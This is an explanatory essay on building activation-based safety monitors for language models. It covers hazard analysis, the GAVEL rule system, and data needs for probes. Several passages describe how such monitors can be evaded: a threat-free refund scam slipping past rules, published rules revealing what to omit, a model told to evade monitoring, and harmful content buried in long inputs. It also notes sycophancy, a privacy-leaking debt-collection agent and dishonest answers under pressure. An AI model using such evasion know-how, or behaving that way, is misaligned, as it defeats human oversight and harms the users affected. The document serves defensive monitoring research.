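Doshi and colleagues propose rules that block certain flows of data, because they don't want to rely on a monitor that only makes a leak less likely. They checked a formal model of the rules with a program called Alloy. It quickly found a sequence of steps that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none among the bounded sequences it explored when they were in place. That guarantee covers only the hazards the analyst wrote down.

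#### Too many hazards, and whose?

STPA takes a lot of work. Rismani and colleagues analysed three cases. For one, a study of an insulin-dosing system, the lead author met researchers monthly for eight months. Another took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

A language model can do the listing much faster. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, and identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50, with people deciding how fine the distinctions should be. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost under two dollars. Some were obvious, but the researchers write that they wouldn't otherwise have thought of others, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. They then designed safeguards for three of the 50. When listing hazards takes so little time and money, most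 of the judgement goes into choosing which to act on, and a harm that isn't chosen can go unaddressed just as if nobody had listed it.

Using a language model also introduces new risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the AI-assisted tools themselves and identifies hazards that include a tampered system description steering the whole analysis.

Different analysts may also draw up different lists. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied coding agents inside a generic AI company. They warn that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly find different hazards, and they call their results exploratory, not exhaustive. One hazard they identify is that the safeguards don't match the deployed model's capabilities. This may matter more than any single bad message, but no probe can detect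 it because it is a fact about the company.

### From past incidents and expert judgement

After an incident, people can identify the kind of behaviour involved and add it to the list. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, a 2021 framework for chatbot safety, describes three types of problem. One is named after Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in March 2016 because it produced offensive language. Another, the "impostor effect", is unsafe advice in an emergency. The third is named after ELIZA, an early chatbot. *Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2023) also calls it the "yea-sayer" effect, and warns that a system might agree with remarks that imply self-harm.

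How broadly people describe an incident affects what they will catch next time. A developer could describe the Tay incident as "repeats racist slogans" or as "picks up bad behaviour from users". The first is easier to label, but the second covers more future failures. Either way, a list built from incidents will tend to lack harms that haven't happened yet, or that happened to people who didn't notice or complain.

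Asking the right experts can fill some of these gaps. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses a language model to score mental-health conversations on 39 dimensions set in advance, including emotional manipulation, unprompted sycophancy and playing along with delusions. Someone who knows how conversations can harm vulnerable people can name such behaviors even if no dataset contains them yet.

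Often, though, expert judgement means that a few researchers pick concepts that seem reasonable. Abdelwahab and colleagues write that they chose ambition, investigation, democracy and envy "somewhat arbitrarily" from the general area of human activities, though they also wanted concepts of different kinds. This did no harm in their study, which was meant to show that the procedure works. They hope others will select and define many more concepts. Their procedure can turn almost any concept into a dataset, but it doesn't help with choosing the concepts. A safety team that chose the same way would have working probes but no reason to think it was monitoring the right concepts.

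### Which method would have listed sycophancy before April 2025?

None of these studies asked this question. The answers below are inferences from the published lists and from the way each method works.

| Method | Example | Would it have listed sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard taxonomy | AILuminate v1.0 | No |
| Dataset | 483 concepts from BeaverTails | Probably not |
| Hazard analysis | STPA on a chatbot | Possibly, depending on the analyst |
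| Incidents and experts | The 2021 chatbot framework | In part, as agreement with harmful remarks |

None of AILuminate's twelve categories covers flattery or excessive agreement. The suicide and self-harm category might have caught some of the worst results of sycophancy, but not a reply that praises a foolish business plan. A broad literature review like MIT's would have been more likely to include sycophancy, because public tests for it already existed.

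The BeaverTails dataset came out in 2023, but its concept vocabulary dates from 2026. The vocabulary's 483 concepts don't include sycophancy, flattery or praise. The closest are "assurance", "emotional support" and "dishonesty". A vocabulary generated earlier would probably have had the same gap, since flattering words rarely look relevant to safety. The DICES list comes closer. It includes a user seeking validation and a model encouraging the user, which together roughly describe sycophancy, although they would also cover deserved encouragement. The researchers added those concepts by hand after the GPT-4o episode.

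STPA could have identified sycophancy by starting with a user who values honest advice. The loss would be acting on bad advice, and the hazard would be a model that agrees with mistaken beliefs. The trail study, published in February 2025, suggests what such an analysis might have found. Hong and colleagues listed inaccurate information as a loss for users, which is close but doesn't single out flattery. They also identified the danger that staff would rely too much on a new version's improvements and upgrade without thorough analysis, which fairly describes OpenAI's decision two months later.

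But one of their proposed safeguards was a feedback loop, in which users' reactions would help the system personalise its recommendations. OpenAI initially assessed that a reward based on users' reactions had helped cause the sycophancy. STPA analysts are supposed to examine each new safeguard for new hazards, so another round might have raised the problem, but only if someone had asked what happens when users reward the wrong answer.

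Experts had the best chance of naming sycophancy, and those at OpenAI did name it before the update. But they had no test that could stop the release, and none of these methods for listing concepts provides one.

By contrast, nobody at the debt-collection firm had thought of the letter to the employer. Almost any of the methods would have helped, as would half an hour with a debt-collection lawyer. AILuminate has a privacy category, the BeaverTails vocabulary contains "disclosure" and "privacy and confidentiality", and STPA leads to the letter in a few steps once somebody lists the debtor's privacy as a value.

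## Can a small reusable vocabulary of concepts cover many harms?

Different harms share parts, so a developer could monitor for the parts and describe each harm as a combination of them. For example, phishing emails, romance scams and fake customer-service chats all tell the victim to do something, and many ask for personal details. A list with one entry per harm gets longer with every new harm, and each entry needs its own definition and examples.

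*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) tries to cover many harms with 23 small concepts, called cognitive elements. Seven are instructions to the user, such as clicking a link or sending money. Three are tasks the model carries out, six are ways of behaving, such as threatening someone or posing as a human, and seven are topics. Boolean rules then define the harms by joining elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for scammers who impersonate the tax authorities is "threaten AND taxation", so a tax adviser's chatbot can discuss taxation without triggering it.

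### From a harm to a rule

The developer starts with a harm that someone has already thought of. The researchers recommend choosing a narrow one, such as automating a financial scam over the phone, rather than "all phone scams". The developer then breaks the harm into activities and topics and names an element for each. If the elements are too narrow, a rule against hate speech has to list every variant, but elements that are too broad bring back the false alarms.

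GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short texts for each element, such as a warning that the reader will regret not paying. The researchers then asked the model they wanted to monitor to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This made the elements easier to detect than just feeding the model the texts. They used the activations from each layer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens.

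One small network detects all 23 elements. It gives each token a separate probability for each element, so the same token can count both as a threat and as being about tax. An element counts as present once its probability passes a threshold on any token in the conversation, and the system then checks the rules. Detection and rule checking together added less than 1% to the time the model took to generate a token.

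Changing a rule requires no retraining if the elements in it already exist. A new element does require more examples and a retrained detector.

The rules check only whether elements occur in the same conversation, not whether they are related. If a model writes a threatening speech for the villain of a novel and later explains value-added tax, it satisfies the tax-scam rule. The system can check a shorter stretch of text, but the researchers usually applied it to the whole conversation.

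### Results on nine kinds of misuse

GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations for each of nine kinds of misuse, and the researchers set aside 50 of each kind for choosing thresholds. They also created 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects for each kind. For racism, these included questions about the history of particular ethnic groups. The most informative comparison is with a classifier trained directly on activations to detect the nine harms, using 1,000 misuse conversations for each. Both systems monitored Mistral-7B, a small open model.

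GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for the classifier. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that a monitor does not flag.

| Misuse | GAVEL's rule | GAVEL | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| SQL injection | SQL query AND incorrect SQL | 0.94 | 0.97 |
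| Delusional thinking | conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR pose as human OR sycophantic) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Election propaganda | create content AND electoral politics | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Racism | create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Tax scam | threaten AND taxation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
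| Romance scam | engage emotionally AND (any instruction OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR pose as human) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Online-shopping scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any instruction | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Average | | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Phishing and election propaganda account for most of GAVEL's lead. On the other seven kinds of misuse, both systems averaged about 0.96, and the classifier did better on tax scams and SQL injection (an attack that sends unauthorized commands to a database).

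The classifier's main weakness was false alarms. It flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none. But the classifier had trained only on examples of misuse, so it had never seen harmless conversations on the same subject. A classifier trained on matched harmful and harmless examples, like the pairs used for the ambition probe, would have been a stronger comparison. GAVEL didn't train on harmless conversations either, which the researchers count as a saving in effort.

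On 1,000 everyday conversations from two public datasets, however, GAVEL raised more false alarms than the classifier. In UltraChat, which consists of instruction-style exchanges, GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of conversations and the classifier 3%. In DialogueSum, the rates were 0.8% and 0%. A service handling 100,000 conversations a day like those in UltraChat would get about 8,800 false alarms from GAVEL.

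The researchers give one figure for all nine rules together, so it isn't clear which rules were responsible. Some are broad. A job application that includes the applicant's home address combines "create content" with "personal information", which is enough to trigger the phishing rule. A neutral guide to voting fits the election rule. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations when given the definitions behind the rules and none without them, which suggests that the election definition covers more than propaganda.

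The near-zero false positive rates on related conversations also depend on the setup. For online-shopping scams, the rate is 0% in the main results, 4% in the comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in an experiment on which activations to read. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so the detector has had less exposure to the way real people and scammers write.

GAVEL's clearest advantage over the GPT-4 judge appeared under an attack that buried the harmful content in irrelevant chatter. GPT-4 caught at most 55% of any kind of misuse and none of the tax scams, while GAVEL caught at least 86% of every kind. The two did about equally well on plain conversations. The researchers ran the attack test only on GAVEL and GPT-4. The ordinary classifier also reads activations and might have done as well, so the result is better evidence for reading activations than for dividing harms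 into elements.

### A tax scam without a threat

Suppose a scammer has a model pose as a tax officer who, instead of threatening the victim, congratulates him on his excellent record and tells him to click a link to claim a refund. The detector may recognise "taxation" with complete confidence, but the tax-scam rule also requires "threaten", so it doesn't fire.

GAVEL can also give a rule made of ANDs a score between 0 and 1, the geometric mean of the probabilities of its elements:

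score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k)^(1/k)

An ordinary tax scam with probabilities of 0.90 for "threaten" and 0.90 for "taxation" scores 0.90. The flattering tax scam, with 0.01 for "threaten" and 0.99 for "taxation", scores √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.10, where a simple average would have given 0.50. The formula gives a low score when either concept is absent, which helps keep false alarms down. But it also means that strong evidence of taxation can't make up for a missing threat.

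Another rule may catch the scam by chance. GAVEL's definition of "engage emotionally" includes flattery, so a conversation with compliments, an attempt to build trust and an instruction to click would satisfy the romance rule. If the officer asks for personal details and payment in gift cards, the online-shopping rule should fire. The alarm would be mislabeled, but a reviewer would at least see the conversation.

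A polite, businesslike fake tax officer who only offers a refund and a link might not trigger any of the nine rules. The detector might well find "taxation", "build trust" and "click", but no rule combines them. Someone who noticed the gap could add the rule "taxation AND build trust AND any instruction" without collecting new examples. They would then have to check how often the rule flags genuine tax helplines, which also try to sound reliable and tell people what to click.

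One of the experiments points to the same weakness. The researchers told the model that it was being monitored and had to reach its goal undetected, for example by using subtle language. GAVEL's recall on tax scams fell from 86% to 71%, though it stayed at 95% or higher on the other eight kinds of misuse. GPT-4 caught 91% of these subtler tax scams when given the same definitions, and all of them without the definitions. Milder threats would explain GAVEL's drop, but the published results don't show which element went undetected.

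### What one missing element disables

In the refund scam, the elements exist and only the rule is missing. A missing element can do more damage than a missing rule because several rules may depend on it. Rozenfeld and colleagues report no experiments with elements removed, but their published rules show what would happen.

Removing any one of 12 of the 23 elements would make at least one of the nine rules impossible to satisfy. Removing "create content" would disable four rules: phishing, election propaganda, racism and anti-LGBTQ content. Removing any one of the other 11 would disable one rule.

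The remaining 11 elements appear only as alternatives inside an OR, so removing one narrows a rule without disabling it, which may be harder to notice. Without "hate speech", for example, the racism rule would still flag threats and appear to work, but it would miss racist content that doesn't threaten anyone.

OpenAI's judge still gave most serious cases at least an intermediate rating when its prompt left out their category, but a Boolean rule includes no general concept of misconduct that could catch such cases.

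Even when an element is in the vocabulary, the detector can fail to recognise it, and every rule that uses it then misses cases. Suppose the detector recognises each element in 95% of the conversations where it occurs, and its errors are independent. A rule that needs two elements then catches about 90% of cases, and one that needs three catches about 86%. If recall for "create content" drops to 80% on some unfamiliar kind of writing, the four rules that use it all catch fewer cases. Separate monitors for each harm don't share an element like this, although they could all fail for another common reason.

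### How far the elements can be reused

In principle, 23 elements can form 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three. Most of these combinations are meaningless, but their number shows why a shared vocabulary is attractive.

In the nine published rules, 14 of the 23 elements appear more than once. Instructions are the most reusable, with all seven appearing in at least two rules, while five of the seven topics appear in only one. Many kinds of scam tell people to click on something, but few involve tax. A harm in a new field will usually need a new topic.

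The researchers also tested a tenth kind of misuse, in which a model secretly promotes a medical service while pretending to give neutral advice. Its rule is "healthcare AND (being deceptive OR promoting) AND (build trust OR role playing)". GAVEL caught 73% of the cases with 1% false positives, while GPT-4 caught 24% with no false positives. That is a good result for GAVEL on a subtle harm, but of the rule's five elements, only "build trust" was among the original 23.

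An element can also be in the vocabulary without ever raising an alarm for the harm it describes. "Sycophantic" is one of the 23 elements, and its definition covers constant praise and uncritical agreement. But the only rule that uses it is the one for delusional thinking, which also requires "conspiratorial". If a chatbot praised a foolish business plan, no rule would fire even if the detector recognised the sycophancy.

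The debt-collection agent's letter to an employer would probably trigger the phishing rule, because the agent is creating content that includes personal information. Many of its legitimate letters to debtors would also trigger the rule, so the firm would soon switch it off. To distinguish the two kinds of letter, the rule would need an element for writing to someone other than the debtor, and none of the 23 elements covers that.

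Combining concepts can sometimes make up for a missing one. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) applies user-written rules to the features of a sparse autoencoder. In the paper's example, the system has no concept for the Golden Gate Bridge but infers it from "Bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA". The inference is approximate, since San Francisco's Bay Bridge fits the same description. A person also still has to think of the rule.

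A computer can also learn the rules. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) starts from labelled examples of a task and typically millions of yes-or-no signals derived from sparse autoencoders. It keeps the most informative signals and searches for a short rule that combines them. Across 24 tasks, the rules used 3.8 features on average and reached a mean accuracy of 80.5%, against 81.7% for a classifier that could use about 16,000 features. So a few concepts may be enough for any one task. The results are weaker evidence that a small vocabulary can cover many tasks, because the program selects features separately for each task from an enormous pool and needs labelled examples every time.

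### Adding missing elements automatically

Rozenfeld and colleagues have released a tool that automates much of the work of extending GAVEL. A person describes a scenario to a chat agent, including what the user and the model say and which safety rule is at risk. Language models then write detection rules, compare them with the existing elements, and write training texts for any missing elements. Another language model checks the results. In parallel, the tool generates conversations for testing the new rules.

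The researchers applied it to material from three outside benchmarks.

| Material | Recall |
|---|---|
| Phishing guidance (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 0.76 |
| Political risk (ReasoningShield) | 0.97 |
| Hate speech about ethnicity (ToxiGen) | 0.91 |
| Homophobic hate speech (ToxiGen) | 0.98 |

Except for phishing, the figures are high for rules that nobody tuned by hand, but the researchers report no false positive rates. The subjects also closely match kinds of misuse for which the researchers had already written rules. The test shows that the tool can work on other people's data, but gives less evidence about how it handles unfamiliar harms.

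The tool finds elements that are missing for a scenario somebody has described, but it doesn't look for scenarios nobody has described. If a person describes tax scams as threatening, the rule will probably require a threat, and the generated test conversations will probably contain one. Neither would then cover the polite refund offer, so the rule would pass its test despite the gap.

### Sharing rules as security teams do

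GAVEL borrows its plan for expanding its collection of elements and rules from cybersecurity, where teams share detection rules for tools such as Snort, which monitors network traffic, and YARA, which identifies malicious files. In slides on *GAVEL*, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) complain that AI developers are all solving the same problems in isolation. They imagine public collections of elements and rules, perhaps including a government standard, that each company could copy, edit and combine with its own private rules.

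The experiments suggest that sharing is practical. The shared material is ordinary text, so each company can run it through its own model and train its own detector. The same texts and rules worked on four small models from different developers, although some of the weaker ones produced noisier activations. English texts also worked for conversations in Spanish and Mandarin, where recall on four kinds of misuse was between 86% and 98%. In July 2026, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* described GAVEL as still a research project, so there is no record yet of how a large public collection would perform.

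Rozenfeld and colleagues expect community contributions to improve coverage over time. This is plausible for harms that somebody already knows about. If each of 20 companies independently has a 10% chance of thinking of a particular harm, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

If nobody has thought of the harm, the chance is zero for each company and for all 20 together. The companies' ideas aren't really independent either. If they all start from the same taxonomy, or ask the same language model to suggest elements, they will tend to overlook the same things, and 20 contributors may add little more than a few would.

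Copied rules also need maintenance. Elastic Security Labs' *Beyond Behaviors*, a security vendor's blog post, describes analysts adding exceptions to detection rules for every new business tool and unusual case. An election rule that suits a chatbot barred from political content would be a nuisance at a newspaper.

Attackers can also read public rules, and a rule such as "threaten AND taxation" shows them what to leave out. Rozenfeld and colleagues reply that avoiding an element is hard because it undermines the attack. That is convincing for a scam that relies on fear, but a scam that offers a refund can work without a threat.

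A shared collection would help the debt-collection firm most if a competitor's agent had already made the same mistake. The competitor could publish an element for writing to third parties and a rule that uses it, and the firm could install both before its own agent wrote to anyone's employer. The competitor would still have had to discover its own agent's letter without that element or rule.

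## How much data does each concept need?

Adding a concept to a monitor requires a written definition and separate sets of labelled examples for training and testing. Researchers have used anything from a single example of a concept to a dataset of more than 15,000, and GAVEL uses 300 for each element. The most detailed study so far suggests that the number needed depends largely on whether examples of one kind of case help a probe recognise the other kinds. Training examples are only part of the work of adding a concept, and they often take less effort than the rest.

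### Defining one concept

Abdelwahab and colleagues, the University of Toronto researchers who built the ambition probe, made datasets for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. For each, they drafted a definition, then had a language model write examples without seeing the draft. Each researcher labelled the examples alone, using both the draft and their own intuition. Labelling revealed features they were relying on but hadn't written down. They added those to the definition and removed others that didn't matter. They reached a final definition after two or three rounds. For example, they defined ambition as a character's desire to reach a goal, a result or a higher status through effort, skill or courage.

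GPT-4o then wrote the paired examples and labelled them with a separate prompt, since there were too many to label by hand. The researchers compared its labels with human ones and revised the labelling prompt until GPT-4o was more than 90% accurate on at least 360 examples.

| Concept | People labelling | Hand-labelled examples in the check | Labelling model's accuracy | Size of final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
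| Ambition | 4 | 360 | 98% | 11,854 |
| Envy | 4 | 471 | 93% | 15,350 |
| Investigation | 1 | 500 | 92% | 8,296 |
| Democracy | 1 | 600 | 92% | 10,270 |

The dataset sizes show how many examples the procedure produced, not how many a probe needs. The accuracy figures are also a little high. For ambition, four people labelled 397 examples, and the researchers left out 37 on which the four were too divided or too unsure, so the 98% is accuracy on fairly clear cases. A monitor will also have to classify unclear ones, such as a debt-collection letter that mentions "further steps" without saying what they are. Only one person labelled the examples for investigation and democracy, so the researchers could not check for disagreement.

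### What pairing prevents

Pairing helps stop a probe from relying on a giveaway word and also removes shortcuts based on the form of a text. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to keep the template's order of subjects and verbs in both halves of a pair. Long sentences, questions and quotations should then be about equally common in both halves, so a probe that relied on them would do little better than guessing. The researchers also discarded pairs with words such as "ambitious" or "aspire".

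Some shortcuts remained. From a template about a woman baking bread, GPT-4o produced one sentence about a woman developing apps and another about a woman sorting family albums. A probe could tell the two sentences apart by detecting business vocabulary.

One of the study's own results suggests that a text's vocabulary is often enough to detect ambition. Before a model's first layer, each token is represented by a row of numbers that doesn't depend on the surrounding text. A probe given only the average of these rows, which carries no information about word order, detected ambition with 87% accuracy, compared with 91 or 92% for probes on the middle and last layers of Llama-3-8B. In longer stories, averaging stopped working, but the score of a probe that read the activations at the latest word still rose and fell as ambition came and went.

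Another limitation is that the prompt for negative examples asked for text with no connection to the concept, not even its opposite. That makes labelling easier, but a safety monitor also needs near misses, such as a stern payment reminder that isn't a threat. For their cyber-attack probes, Kramár and colleagues had security experts select and label harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

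### How quickly a probe learns

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how a probe improves as its training set grows. The study covers three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

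Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by four language models, using several random selections at each size. It tested the probes on 6,462 conversations in fourteen test sets, each containing a different kind of conversation. The sets for high-stakes situations contain general chats, medical records, conversations between doctors and patients, and requests to an agent with software tools. The main results come from probes on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google.

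AUROC usually rises quickly at first and then levels off. To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with a formula:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets the curve's steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual gain, because the denominator is 2 when n equals m.

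Suppose a probe starts at 0.50 and approaches 0.90 as training examples are added, with k = 1. With a half-gain size of 22, it reaches 0.70 after 22 examples and about 0.81 after 80. With a half-gain size of 164, it reaches only 0.63 after 80 examples and needs nearly 600 to get to 0.81.

Those two half-gain sizes are the study's medians. The table's other columns give the range across the four models that wrote the examples, for probes on Gemma.

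| Concept | Median half-gain size | AUROC lost by training on 80 examples instead of 590 | Training size at which improvement stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 22 | 0.007–0.024 | 110–170 |
| Harmful reply | 22 | 0.013–0.055 | 110–350 |
| Following instructions | 164 | 0.076–0.208 | 350 to more than 590 |

Improvement is considered to have stopped when doubling the data would gain no more than 0.01. For high-stakes situations and harmful replies, 80 examples gave nearly the same result as 590. For instruction-following, two of the four curves were still rising at 590 examples.

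The instruction probes also needed the most data on two mid-sized models. Across the study's three smaller models, 10 of the 18 curves were still rising at 590 examples, and on the smallest model the probe hardly learned to detect instruction-following. A developer with a small model may therefore need more than 80 examples.

Checkervarty found that the concept and the test set together accounted for 42 to 45% of the variation in half-gain size. The model that wrote the examples, the model being probed and the amount of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10%. The study also tried to predict half-gain size in advance from 118 measurements of the test data, and none did better than knowing which concept it was.

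### Why instruction-following needs more

Instruction-following may simply be harder to detect. To test this, Checkervarty labelled every training example with its kind. The six kinds of failure to follow instructions include refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, and answering an earlier question again. For each kind, it compared training on that kind alone, on the whole mixed set, and on the mixed set without that kind.

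Three statistics summarise the comparison.

R is the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by the half-gain size of a set containing only the one kind. If a probe needs 10 examples of unjustified refusals, or 50 mixed examples, to reach half its gain in detecting refusals, R is 5. R is 1 if examples of every kind help equally, and about the number of kinds if only examples of the same kind help.

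G is the share of the improvement that remains when the kind is left out of training. If the mixed set raises AUROC on refusals by 0.30, and the same set without refusals raises it by 0.20, G is 0.67.

T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. A developer can calculate it from the generated examples alone, without a separate test set.

The next table gives medians for generated examples, then for a smaller set of "real samples", the study's term for examples taken from existing datasets.

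| Statistic | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, one kind alone | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, mixed set | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| R | 1.2 / 1.5 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 5.3 / 4.7 |
| G | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.51 |
| T | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

When the examples are all of one kind, a probe makes half its gain within about 7 to 17 of them, whatever the concept. The number of examples needed differs greatly between concepts only when the set mixes several kinds. A probe trained to detect high-stakes situations in medical records can mostly detect them in chats too, but one trained to detect unjustified refusals is of little use for detecting replies that contradict a document.

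On generated examples, instruction-following needs about ten times as much mixed data as the other two concepts, but only 1.6 times as much data per kind. On a logarithmic scale these gaps are 0.99 and 0.21, so the per-kind gap accounts for about a fifth of the total. Checkervarty attributes the remaining 79% to coverage, the title's term for how well examples of some kinds stand in for others. The corresponding figure on real samples is 66%. Coverage in this sense is different from the share of failures that a list of concepts includes.

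One objection is that instruction-following needs more data simply because the study divides it into six kinds and the other concepts into four. Checkervarty replies that the four kinds of high-stakes situation could also have required four times the data, but didn't. The kinds are about equally distinct in the model's activations under all three concepts, though instruction-following is the only concept where examples of one kind can't replace examples of another. This answers the counting objection well, but it doesn't rule out that "failing to follow instructions" covers several different failures, which would explain why each needs its own examples.

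The ordering of the three concepts is more reliable than the exact values because it appears in both generated and real data. The claim that variety matters more than difficulty depends heavily on one demanding concept. The estimates are also noisy. For individual kinds of instruction failure, R ranged from 1.1 to 266 depending on which model wrote the examples. The uncertainty in the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten for about a third of all the fitted curves.

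Checkervarty turns T into a rule for estimating R, where K is the number of kinds:

R ≈ 1 + 2 × (K − 1) × (1 − T)

Suppose the debt-collection firm lists five ways its agent could reveal a debt to a third party. If a probe trained on one of them scores 0.90 on the others, R is about 1.8. The half-gain size for the mixed set is then 1.8 times the per-kind figure of 7 to 17, or about 13 to 31 examples. If the probe scores 0.60, R is 4.2 and the half-gain size is about 29 to 71 examples. The firm would want several times the half-gain size, because half the gain is rarely enough.

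The rule came within a factor of two of the measured R in 12 of 14 cases with real samples and 8 of 13 with generated ones. It also tended to underestimate R where accuracy mattered most. For generated instruction examples, it predicted a typical R of 3.0, but the measured value was 6.3. Examples of different kinds written by one model may resemble one another more than real cases do, which would make T too high. A firm with only generated text should probably allow for more data than the rule indicates.

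### Starting from a few real cases

Generated examples suit concepts that someone can describe well. After an incident, a developer may instead have three real examples of the misconduct and thousands of harmless conversations.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this situation in a workshop paper, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained several types of probe on 1 to 10 positive examples and compared using an equal number of negatives with using all the negatives available. The probes were trained to detect spam emails, with up to 1,750 negatives, and dishonest answers that a model gave under pressure even though it could answer correctly, with 340 negatives.

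Training on all the negatives generally worked better than balanced training. The table shows the average improvement for the five best probes, with recall measured at a 1% false positive rate.

| Task | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
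| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |

This is useful because harmless conversations are very easy to collect. But the benefit didn't carry over reliably to a different kind of message. When the researchers tested the email probes on spam text messages, using all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails modelled on the few real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised recall by 10.4 points on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Generating ten or twenty times as many made most probes worse, probably because they learned GPT-4o-mini's style. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other.

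Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that success on spam, a simple concept for a modern model, doesn't guarantee success on new, complex forms of misalignment. If a misaligned model were the only one able to write further examples of its own misconduct, people might be unable to judge whether those examples were accurate or varied.

The tasks were also easier because the researchers kept only emails that the model had classified correctly, to test whether a probe could find something the model knew. A developer investigating an unfamiliar failure can't select cases this way and may not know whether the model represents the concept clearly.

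A few real cases are also unlikely to include every kind of case. If the firm's three examples are all letters to employers, adding many harmless letters will help the probe recognise other letters to employers. The probe may still miss a voicemail that a relative can hear, depending on how well the concept transfers. Checkervarty's results suggest that transfer varies a lot.

### A budget for 100 concepts

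The low estimate for training data is 80 examples per concept, which was nearly enough for high-stakes situations and harmful replies on Gemma. The high estimate is 11,440, the average size of the four datasets from Abdelwahab and colleagues, who held back a fifth of each for testing. The range for human labels also comes from their work, where one person gave 500 labels for investigation and four people gave 2,000 in total for envy. The last row counts the labelled conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training and then to test the probes, 1,156 for harmful replies and 6,316 for high-stakes situations.

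| Item | Per concept | 100 concepts, low | 100 concepts, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 80 or 11,440 | 8,000 | 1,144,000 |
| Labels from people | 500 or 2,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Examples for tuning and testing | 1,156 or 6,316 | 115,600 | 631,600 |

The high training figure is 143 times the low one. If all 100 concepts behaved like instruction-following, 590 examples each would total 59,000, though some probes would still be improving with that many. The high figure is therefore best read as the amount one careful project produced, since nothing shows that a probe needs so much.

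In the low budget, tuning and testing use 14 times as many examples as training. A developer who reads that a probe needs 80 examples could easily miss this. Eighty examples may be enough to train the probe, but not to also test whether it works on each kind of case or at a low false positive rate.

#### Generation

Language models write the training examples, so generating them mostly takes computing power. The studies measure the data by number of examples, not by cost. Writing the prompts also takes some skill. Abdelwahab and colleagues revised their prompts repeatedly, reviewing 50 pairs after each change.

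#### Human checking

If we assume one label takes 20 seconds, 50,000 labels would take one person about 280 hours, or 7 working weeks, and 200,000 would take about 1,100 hours, or 28 weeks. This estimate leaves out the rounds of discussion over each definition. A firm can't easily hand those discussions to a language model, because their purpose is to find out what people mean by the concept.

#### Test sets

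Two language models judged the labels in Checkervarty's harmful-reply and instruction test data, and a person then checked 30 to 40% by hand. Checking 30% of the low budget's 115,600 examples would take another 190 hours at the same speed, and probably longer because most are whole conversations.

A concept monitored to guard against serious attacks needs still more data. Kramár and colleagues tested their cyber-attack probes on nine separate measures, four for false alarms and five for missed attacks. An attention probe trained only on short inputs missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. Training on long inputs cut this to 1.3% but took 22 times the resources. A version the researchers redesigned missed 3% after training on short inputs alone. Better design can sometimes replace resource-intensive training data, but the researchers still needed a test set of long inputs to discover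 the problem.

#### Retraining for new models

A firm that moves to a new model can reuse the labelled texts and only has to train new probes on that model's activations. Abdelwahab and colleagues report about 1,080 hours on one graphics processor for all their experiments, which covered four concepts on seven models. That averages 39 hours per concept per model, or about 3,900 hours for 100 concepts on one new model. A firm would need much less time, because the researchers tried every layer, repeated the training several times and ran control experiments.

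Changes to an existing model can take less work to handle. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested old probes on updated versions of two small open models. Compressing a model to save memory did little damage to the probes' performance. After fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in between 43 and 54% of the tests. Privacy probes were the most fragile, which is a problem for a firm worried about revealing debts.

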